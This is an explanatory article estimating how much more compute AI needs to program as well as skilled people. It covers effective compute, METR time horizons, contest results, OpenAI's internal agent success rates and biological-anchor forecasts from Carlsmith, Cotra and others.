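# How much more computing power AI needs to program as well as people, and what large funding changes

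## What "human-level programming" and "orders of magnitude of compute" mean

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and computer code. Since the early 2020s they have been able to write working software from a description in ordinary English, and their developers have kept improving them with more hardware and better methods. Forecasters have long disagreed about how much more hardware these systems would need to program as well as a skilled person. Their estimates range from roughly what AI companies already own to a million times as much.

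OpenAI tracks how often its agents (language models that work through a task by running commands and editing files) finish research assignments without human help. In October 2026 they finished an estimated 35% of the assignments that would take a person four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If OpenAI kept its methods the same but used a hundred times the hardware, whether the agents could do an engineer's whole job would depend on what the extra hardware was used for and what counted as the whole job.

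### Counting compute

AI researchers call computing power "compute" and measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* distinguishes the total number of operations in a training run from the number per second that a chip or cluster of chips sustains. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total. If ten thousand chips each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for a hundred days, they perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

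Training runs differ so much in size that people compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and six are a factor of a million. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, has estimated the training compute of several well-known ones:

| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
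|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | about 3 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 70 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,700 |

Training compute grew by a little over three orders of magnitude in five years, and a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. There seems to be no public outside estimate of the compute used to train the closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so only the developers know how much a hundred times today's compute would be.

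Heffernan cites Epoch AI's figure that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held, a hundredfold increase would take just under three years and a millionfold increase more than eight. A hundredfold increase in compute takes fewer than a hundred times as many chips, because chips get faster and companies train models for longer. Since 2018 the number of chips in a leading run has grown about 1.7-fold a year, the length of the run 1.5-fold and the speed of the chips 1.4-fold. The spending is mostly capital expenditure, which is money spent on lasting assets such as data centers and chips, and it takes time after the money is committed to get the machines running.

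### Three things to spend it on

Training compute is all the computation used to make a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to a score, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. The balance between these stages has shifted. OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models, which have only been through pretraining. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi points out that the figures hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from the move to models that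 reason before they answer. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text, but it gives a reason not to judge a model by the size of its pretraining run.

A finished model also uses compute each time it works on something, which is called run-time compute, or inference. With a hundred times as much run-time compute, the same model can reason for longer, make many attempts and keep the best, or run a hundred times as many copies side by side. Heffernan puts inference at roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

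Laboratories use the rest for experiments, which test ideas in runs that never become products. This compute does not improve any existing model, and it helps later only if an experiment turns up a better method. Published totals do not always cover the same uses. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), for example, includes training and experiments but not inference in its reconstruction of OpenAI's research compute.

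Memory is a separate constraint. A chip has to hold both the model and the text it is working on. Every model also has a context window, which limits how much text it can take into account at once. A contest puzzle fits easily in that window, but a company's code may not, because it can run to hundreds of thousands of lines or more.

### Effective compute

Algorithms and training data improve over time, as hardware does. Better algorithms and data let a model reach the same ability with less training compute, which is usually called algorithmic progress. Researchers put both kinds of improvement on one scale by multiplying them. Whitfill and colleagues write C for training compute in FLOP and A for the algorithmic multiplier, so effective compute is A × C.

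For example, a company might train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in a starting year, when A is set to 1. Two years later it trains a new model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods that need only a fifth as much compute for the same result, so A is 5. Effective compute is then 5 × 4 × 10²⁶ = 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Hardware contributed a factor of 4 and methods a factor of 5, so the new model is about as capable as one trained with the old methods on twenty times the original compute.

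This is why "a hundred times more compute" is ambiguous unless the methods stay fixed. One guess, from an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Suppose a programming ability needs 100 times more training compute than is available today. After a year of better methods, it would need 10 times today's compute on the central guess, 50 times at the slow end of the interval, and twice at the fast end.

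Multiplying A by C assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but the Epoch AI essay describes evidence that some methods save far more at large scale. The phrase "the same ability" also has no meaning until someone picks a test. A data set of programming exercises might help as much as ten times the compute on a coding benchmark and barely help on legal questions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model of AI progress uses effective compute, acknowledged the need for a test in a 2026 update. It also called the idea that one number for training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught".

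### Four meanings of "human-level"

"As good as a human programmer" can mean at least four things, and current systems stand at very different distances from them.

Programming contests are the narrowest measure of human-level programming. A contest problem comes with a complete statement, contestants start from an empty file, and hidden tests determine within seconds whether a program is correct. A round lasts a few hours, and nobody has to maintain the winning code afterwards.

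Fixing an isolated issue in existing code is closer to paid work. SWE-bench, the best-known test of this, uses problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the report, and must write a change that makes the relevant tests pass. It has to navigate code that other people wrote, but someone has already noticed and described the problem, and most of the fixes are short.

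An AI completing a long project alone loses much of that help. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) divides the gap between benchmark tasks and real engineering into steps of rising difficulty. The first step is software projects that would take a person about a month and involve changing up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and ready-made tests. The AI has to succeed 80% of the time, at a human's cost and speed. Next, the code base grows to more than 500,000 lines, of which the AI must change over 20,000. After that, the AI has no ready-made tests and only a vague description of what the project should deliver. It then has to handle several projects that depend on one another, and finally the specialized work that AI companies do in-house. An AI could excel at the first step but get stuck once the tests are removed, because it would have to judge for itself whether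 its work was any good.

Replacing a company's engineers is the broadest target, and the AI Futures Project has two milestones for it. The current one is the automated coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers than stop using AIs". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition: with the AI and no human coders, the company would move as fast as it does today with its human coders and no AI, while using no more than 5% of its compute to run the AI. Human coders may still be useful at that point, because a company with both could move faster than a company with only one.

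The older milestone, the superhuman coder, is much harder to reach. Lifland and Jurkovic define it as a system whose agents each complete coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, again on 5% of its compute. A company with 1,000 research engineers could run 30,000 agents, and a job that takes its best engineer a month would take an agent a day. The definition covers the coding involved in AI research, such as implementing experiments, but not choosing which experiments to run.

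Both milestones limit how much compute can be used to run the model, which matters for the hundredfold question. A model that could do every coding task but needed half the company's chips would meet neither milestone. If the company had ten times as many chips, the same model would fit within the 5% limit for an automated coder without being any more capable.

### Time horizon

To connect these targets with compute, forecasters need a measure of programming ability that can keep rising over many generations of models. Most use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Percentage scores on benchmarks work poorly for this purpose because they can't rise above 100.

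METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its collection. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks, records the successes and failures, and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In a simple form the curve is

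success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls off. Take an imaginary agent with h = 4 hours and k = 1. It succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours and its 80% time horizon is one hour, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

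A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for four hours. Lifland and Jurkovic calculated that the AIs in METR's early data were on average about five times faster than people. The measure caught on because it rose so regularly. METR (2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR has since had to add longer tasks to keep up, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now reach about a working week.

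That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 35% on assignments of four to eight hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon measures benchmark performance and badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He says this is because benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and such tasks are tidier than most jobs. He is right at least that hours of benchmark tasks and hours of real work are not interchangeable.

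Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project noted two smaller flaws, though he doubted that either makes much difference in practice. The people who set the human times were not equally skilled, and the stronger ones tended to take the longer tasks. Also, a model's measured horizon can fall when the model improves on short tasks, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and may cross the 50% line earlier.

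An elasticity describes how ability, measured as a time horizon in hours, changes with effective compute, measured in FLOP. It is the percentage change in time horizon when effective compute rises by one percent. A hundredfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon 100 times as long if the elasticity is 1, but only 10 times as long if it is 0.5.

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about how long the horizon must be for a superhuman coder. Lifland's central estimate was ten years on METR's kind of task, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Because of this 80-fold difference alone, Lifland's estimate requires 80 times as much effective compute as Jurkovic's at a constant elasticity of 1, and 6,400 times as much at 0.5. In its later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated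 coder. It now gives the most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up the engineers who use it.

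## How close current systems are to skilled programmers

### Contests

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organizer, invites a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo every year for its World Tour Finals. In the algorithmic division, contestants look for efficient ways to compute exact answers to mathematically hard problems. In the heuristic division, contestants compete for the highest score on one open-ended task. In 2025 an OpenAI model led the heuristic division for most of its ten hours, until the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly overtook it. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithmic division.

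In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The organizers chose a heuristic problem meant to help the humans, but the system still won by a wide margin. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate. In the seven-hour algorithmic division, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

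AI therefore needs no more compute to match skilled programmers in contests. Going from narrowly losing to winning easily did not take an enormous increase either. If OpenAI's training compute grew fivefold in the year between the two finals, in line with the industry average, and its methods improved at the rate Epoch AI guessed, its effective compute rose about fiftyfold. Considering only the uncertainty about methods, the increase could have been anywhere from 10-fold to 250-fold.

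### Fixes that maintainers would accept

SWE-bench checks only whether a fix passes the tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. A March 2026 METR note, cited in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), found that maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the fixes that passed, for poor code quality and breaches of convention.

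If a model passes the tests on 80% of issues and maintainers reject half of those fixes, they would accept its work on only 40%. But judging a model by its first submission is harsh, because a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, and an agent could often do the same.

Current systems look more capable when judged by code that has already been through review. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the 41 core contributors who work on it. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change that OpenAI accepted, and Epoch AI added up the hours for each contributor on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate. The share was 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025, based on only 101 contributor-days,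 and about 1% in the second half of that year.

Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. The estimates also varied by model, and on the median change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Even so, the rise since late 2025 is too steep to dismiss. It is consistent with the maintainers' rejections, because on Codex an engineer chose the work and could correct the code before anyone accepted it, while an agent on SWE-bench had no such help.

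### Projects that take days or weeks

For much of 2026 nobody could say how long a task the best models could handle, because METR was running out of tasks that they failed. Its January collection had 228 tasks, and METR counted only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looked at the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR estimated that the model's 50% horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time, was about 12 hours of human work, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

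The formula for the time horizon shows where such a wide interval comes from. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of 16-hour tasks and METR has nothing longer to give it. The success rate has not yet fallen to 50%, so METR has to extend the curve past its data, and the answer depends on the steepness k:

h = 16 × 3^(1/k) hours

The horizon is 28 hours if k is 2, 48 hours if k is 1 and 144 hours if k is 0.5. Results on shorter tasks help estimate k only if success keeps falling at the same rate on longer ones. METR also guessed how long people would take on many of its longest tasks, because paying experts to spend days on each is expensive. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and METR's David Rein called the figure for Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy" (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

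In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues introduced much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. They found that the best models had horizons of about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025.

In January Cotra, who works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought that was much too low and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. A 40-hour working week falls between the two forecasts, although METR's mix of tasks has changed since she made them.

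Agents have done much longer jobs when someone told them exactly what to build. Cotra lists a web browser, a compiler for the C programming language and the conversion of a large game to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than a 12-hour horizon would suggest. A C compiler suits an agent unusually well because C has a detailed published standard and a vast number of existing programs to test the compiler on.

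Cotra also doubts that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks. One person has to keep a one-hour debugging job in mind from start to finish, but a team would normally split a year of work into pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might act as managers and divide a project of any size among the others, so the last stretch to human-level programming could be short. Her main reservation is that splitting the work well is hard. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months, which is too long a task for an agent with an 80-hour horizon.

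### Work that no test can mark

Almost everything METR measured before November was scored automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, sees this as a reason to disregard the trend. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work: the agent does not deal with other agents, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have consequences. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

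METR has started to test this sort of work. In one exercise, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, as its own researchers do. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

METR rated the newest models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. This seems at odds with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps the bar stands for competent work, and METR would want to run only a design that was better than competent. Two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to estimate a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

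Epoch AI has run a similar experiment, giving models realistic, open-ended tasks from its staff's work and grading the results by hand to the standard it applies to employees. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that in October 2026 the models did the well-defined parts of these tasks reliably but failed at the open-ended parts. A month later, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two highest on its index of general capability, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard.

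Epoch AI is a single employer, and its work is as much research as programming. Its tests are still better evidence about whether AI can replace staff than another coding benchmark would be, because the graders know what work they would have accepted from a colleague. The tests also show that a model can lead on the benchmarks and still not do a job well enough.

The most likely explanation is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a computer can score a program or a mathematical answer in seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was good may take months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress has recently sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

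### OpenAI's record of its own agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents perform in an actual job. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company used an AI classifier to review the tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

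OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its November update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents still finished fewer than half of tasks lasting two to eight hours without help. Between March and October, the share finished without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to the 35% mentioned earlier on tasks of four to eight hours.

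The rates vary a great deal with the kind of work. TechRadar gives OpenAI's figures for the broad categories, and OpenAI's own post gives some narrower ones:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

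Writing code to run and serve models is specialized but ordinary software engineering, and agents fail at it three times out of four. This would hurt a company that lost its engineers much more than the agents' average success rate suggests, because the company needs every kind of work done. TechRadar also reports that agents' work sometimes looks finished but contains mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

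OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The headcount question is close to the choice that defines an automated coder, between a company's engineers and its AI. The survey was hypothetical and covered research staff in general, not only engineers, so the result does not mean that OpenAI is 40% of the way to an automated coder. Still, 40% is surprisingly high for tools that fail on most half-day tasks when left alone. The researchers seem to get most of the benefit from agents that they supervise.

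### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

Ramez Naam thinks that figures like OpenAI's should replace the benchmark trend as a guide to the future. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes (their 80% horizon), after an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He gets nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. Extrapolating METR's horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index gives much longer 80% horizons, roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his estimates. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

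If he is right about the size of the gap, the compute estimates change a lot. Closing a 33-fold gap in time horizon takes 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute at an elasticity of 1, and three orders at 0.5.

Part of the gap arises because the two measures time different people. METR's task lengths are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. A nine-hour benchmark task might then take the engineer who maintains that code about an hour. With the full tenfold correction, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold. That corresponds to half an order of magnitude of effective compute at an elasticity of 1, or one order at 0.5. Ten is the top of the range, though, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

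Naam's claim about growth is weaker, because it depends on the 80% success rate. A rough calculation from OpenAI's November figures shows how much. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of tasks in the two groups and fit the logistic formula to the success rates for March and for October:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
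| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | about 19 months |

Each fit uses only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of those points, so the numbers could easily be off. The pattern is still informative because the same agents, over the same seven months, produced one trend not much slower than METR's and another that hardly moved. The curve became flatter as agents got much better at long tasks without becoming correspondingly more dependable on short ones.

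One possible cause is that some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. If 15% of tasks fail this way, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. With k at 1, that lowers its 80% horizon from a quarter of its underlying 50% horizon to a sixteenth. Naam's allowance for bad requests and tools is meant to remove this effect, and he finds that it changes his conclusions little. The main question to settle between him and the forecasters he criticizes is probably whether this allowance is large enough.

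OpenAI's researchers also may not have given their agents equally hard work throughout. OpenAI reports that they now delegate more high-level tasks and longer ones. If the four-hour tasks of October were harder than those of March, the success rates understate progress. Other biases work in the opposite direction. People learn which jobs an agent does well and hand over more of those. The September analysis also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which were probably among the messier ones.

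Naam makes the stronger case about present ability. Agents said to handle "a working week" of work still can't be left unsupervised for that long. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months, which suggests that the progress isn't confined to benchmarks.

### Which targets AI has met

AI has met the target for programming contests. On isolated issues, it writes fixes that pass the tests, but maintainers rejected about half of those fixes in the comparison METR described. On long projects, AI has a measured success rate of 50% on work that takes a person a week. It has therefore probably not reached Lifland and Jurkovic's first step, an 80% success rate on work that takes a month, except on projects with unusually complete specifications.

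Replacing a company's engineers is further off. OpenAI states that people remain central to its research, and agents there still fail on most half-day tasks without help. Anthropic may be ahead, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative.

Agents' remaining failures are usually explained by the lack of an automatic test. This explanation fits METR's evaluation designs, Epoch AI's open-ended tasks and the rejected fixes, but it fits OpenAI's figures less well. Agents succeed at 69% of communication tasks, even though work such as a status report can't be tested automatically, and at 25% of tasks that involve code for serving models, which is easy to run and time.

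A better description might be that agents fail when the task statement leaves out most of what they need to know. An agent writing a report on an experiment can read the results it needs. But a good change to a serving system may depend on how the company's other systems behave and which shortcuts its engineers have learned to avoid, and much of that is not written down. The same is true of a maintainer's taste and of what makes an evaluation worth running.

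This affects how much extra compute would help. Companies can readily spend more of it on reinforcement learning with tasks that a computer can score, and AI systems are quickly getting better at those tasks. It is harder to predict how much of that ability will carry over to work where the agent has to find out for itself what a good result would be.

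## Early estimates from the brain and from the first language models

In 2020 the best language model, GPT-3, could not do a programmer's job. The human brain was the only working example forecasters could study to estimate how much compute the job would take. Some of them estimated how much computation a brain performs and then how much compute it would take to train a model of that size. Others compared the test scores of small and large language models and extended the trend until it reached human scores. We can now check some of these forecasts against six years of new models.

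### The computing power of a brain

Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations per second would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do.

Carlsmith mainly counts the signals that pass between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a typical neuron fires once every one to ten seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain.

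He also tried scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. An old estimate that the retina performs a billion calculations a second implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals use far more computation, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to do a brain's work, and he put the chance that the work requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. A $10,000 chip of the time could perform up to 10¹⁴, so ten of them would reach 10¹⁵. But that figure covers only running the right software, which he assumed someone already had.

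Carlsmith's estimate is hard to test because it covers every task a brain can do and assumes software that may not exist. A rough calculation suggests that much of programming needs less computing power. Language models that use about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time already write useful code. Running one takes about two operations per parameter for each piece of text, so writing 50 pieces a second takes about 10¹³ FLOP per second, the bottom of his main range.

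### From running a brain to training a model

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. She meant AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, which is a much higher bar than programming well.

She guessed that human engineers would design something about ten times less efficient than a brain, so her model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thought at human speed. Existing neural networks have a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters, from which she inferred about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3. Bigger models also need more training examples. She combined these quantities in one formula:

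training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the compute for one second of thought, H is the number of seconds of thought behind each training example, and P is the number of parameters. The number of examples is K × Pᵅ. Her worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so the model needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example takes one second of thought, training takes about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Cotra calls H the effective horizon length. Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback on each guess immediately. If a model learns to run software projects and gets feedback only from the finished product, each example might take months of simulated work. The computing power needed for training rises in proportion to H.

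Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she considered three categories. The middle horizon in each is about a thousand times as long as in the one before, and this adds roughly three orders of magnitude to the cost each time. The blogger Scott Alexander popularized a rounded version, Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, with horizons of a few minutes, a few hours and a few years:

| Horizon category | Middle value of H | Alexander's rounded requirement | Cotra's own median |
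|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 10³³ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | about a year | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP |

Alexander assumes 10³⁰ FLOP per second of horizon, so his three figures correspond to horizons of one second, 17 minutes and 12 days. These are shorter than the horizons in his labels, which is why Cotra's medians are higher.

Cotra listed writing code among the tasks that a model could probably learn through training on short horizons. She suggested rewarding the model when its code compiled, passed its tests or pleased a reviewer, which is close to how companies later trained coding models. She gave long horizons some weight because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. People evolved that ability through selection over whole generations, so she thought training might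 need feedback on a similar timescale.

Cotra also tried three cruder comparisons. The first was a human lifetime: a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. She set the median for this comparison a thousand times higher, at about 10²⁷, partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. She then raised it to about 10²⁸, because companies could already afford the lower amounts and had not built anything transformative. The second comparison was evolution, in which all nervous systems together performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The third used the size of the human genome as the number of parameters and gave about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. In the final weighting, she gave 30% to the medium horizon, 20% to the short horizon, 15% to the long horizon, 10% each to the genome and evolution, and 5% to the human lifetime. She gave the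 remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

Daniel Dewey avoided the horizon problem in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) by assuming that a model able to match one second of brain activity could build longer reasoning by repeating that step. He estimated that 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters would be enough, and thought projects costing $1 billion to $100 billion might eventually reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP. For simplicity, he also assumed that methods would not improve significantly for 20 to 50 years. By mid-2022 he was warning that the page felt out of date, because researchers had found a better balance between model size and training data.

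### Scoring the biological anchors

Cotra's requirements assume the methods of 2020, so they should be compared with the effective compute of later models, which counts improvements in methods since 2020. The table shows effective compute at two rates of improvement. The threefold yearly rate is an Epoch AI figure that Alexander (2026) uses in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to score Cotra's forecast. The tenfold yearly rate is the central guess in the Epoch AI newsletter essay mentioned earlier, and it may be too high for the whole period.

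| Year and programming level | Raw compute of a large run | Effective compute, methods improving 3× a year | Effective compute, methods improving 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: cannot do a programmer's job | 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 2023: writes short programs | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2025: narrowly loses a heuristic contest | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³¹ |
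| 2026: wins contests, does half of week-long tasks | about 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2.5 × 10³³ |

Grok 4 stands in for the OpenAI model that competed in 2025 because that model's compute is not public. The raw figure for 2026 assumes another year of fivefold growth, so the last row is the least certain.

AI mastered programming contests with about a four-thousandth of the raw compute in Cotra's short-horizon requirement. Most of that gap comes from better methods. The systems of 2026 have between a fifth of and 250 times her short-horizon median in effective compute. Even the high figure is below her medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴. Using her medium or long horizon to estimate the compute needed to win contests, or to complete half of week-long tasks, would have given too high a figure.

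Cotra, though, was estimating the compute needed for transformative AI, which has not arrived, so her medium and long estimates can't be tested yet. Her lifetime estimate can be tested, at least roughly. Effective compute passed 10²⁸ FLOP some time ago at either rate without producing transformative AI, so that estimate's median was too low.

Alexander thinks the short horizon is also ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is increasingly able to do tasks that take hours. That seems premature, because he is using METR's time horizon, the length of task a trained model can finish, whereas H is the amount of work behind each piece of feedback during training. Models might learn from short tasks and still be able to do long ones, which Cotra listed as a reason a short horizon could be enough. Assuming the slower rate of improvement in methods, effective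 compute also has not yet reached her short-horizon median.

Her clearest error was about how fast compute would grow. According to the figures Alexander cites, she expected effective compute to rise 3.6-fold a year, but it rose 10.7-fold, which is a 700-fold difference over six years. Most of the difference came from better methods. She expected these to add about 30% a year, but they added about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition and, to be cautious, assumed slower progress than it found. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her model.

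### One gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, made one of the lowest estimates. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed. His standard for human-level ability was the great mathematician John von Neumann, so such a system would be more than capable of an ordinary programmer's work.

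Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but uses the lower part of the range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second, and allows one FLOP for each. He then argues that simulating neurons is wasteful, just as a laptop would take vastly longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. He thinks implementing the brain's learning method directly might take 100 times less computation than simulating neurons, though he doesn't justify that number. Even without this saving, his upper figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is about what the card can do.

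More surprisingly, he estimates that the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds about 100 billion bits of memory, or roughly 10 gigabytes. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of general knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge compresses to about 10 billion bits. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate about the same total. That total is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse, and the card could read through all of it about 100 times a second.

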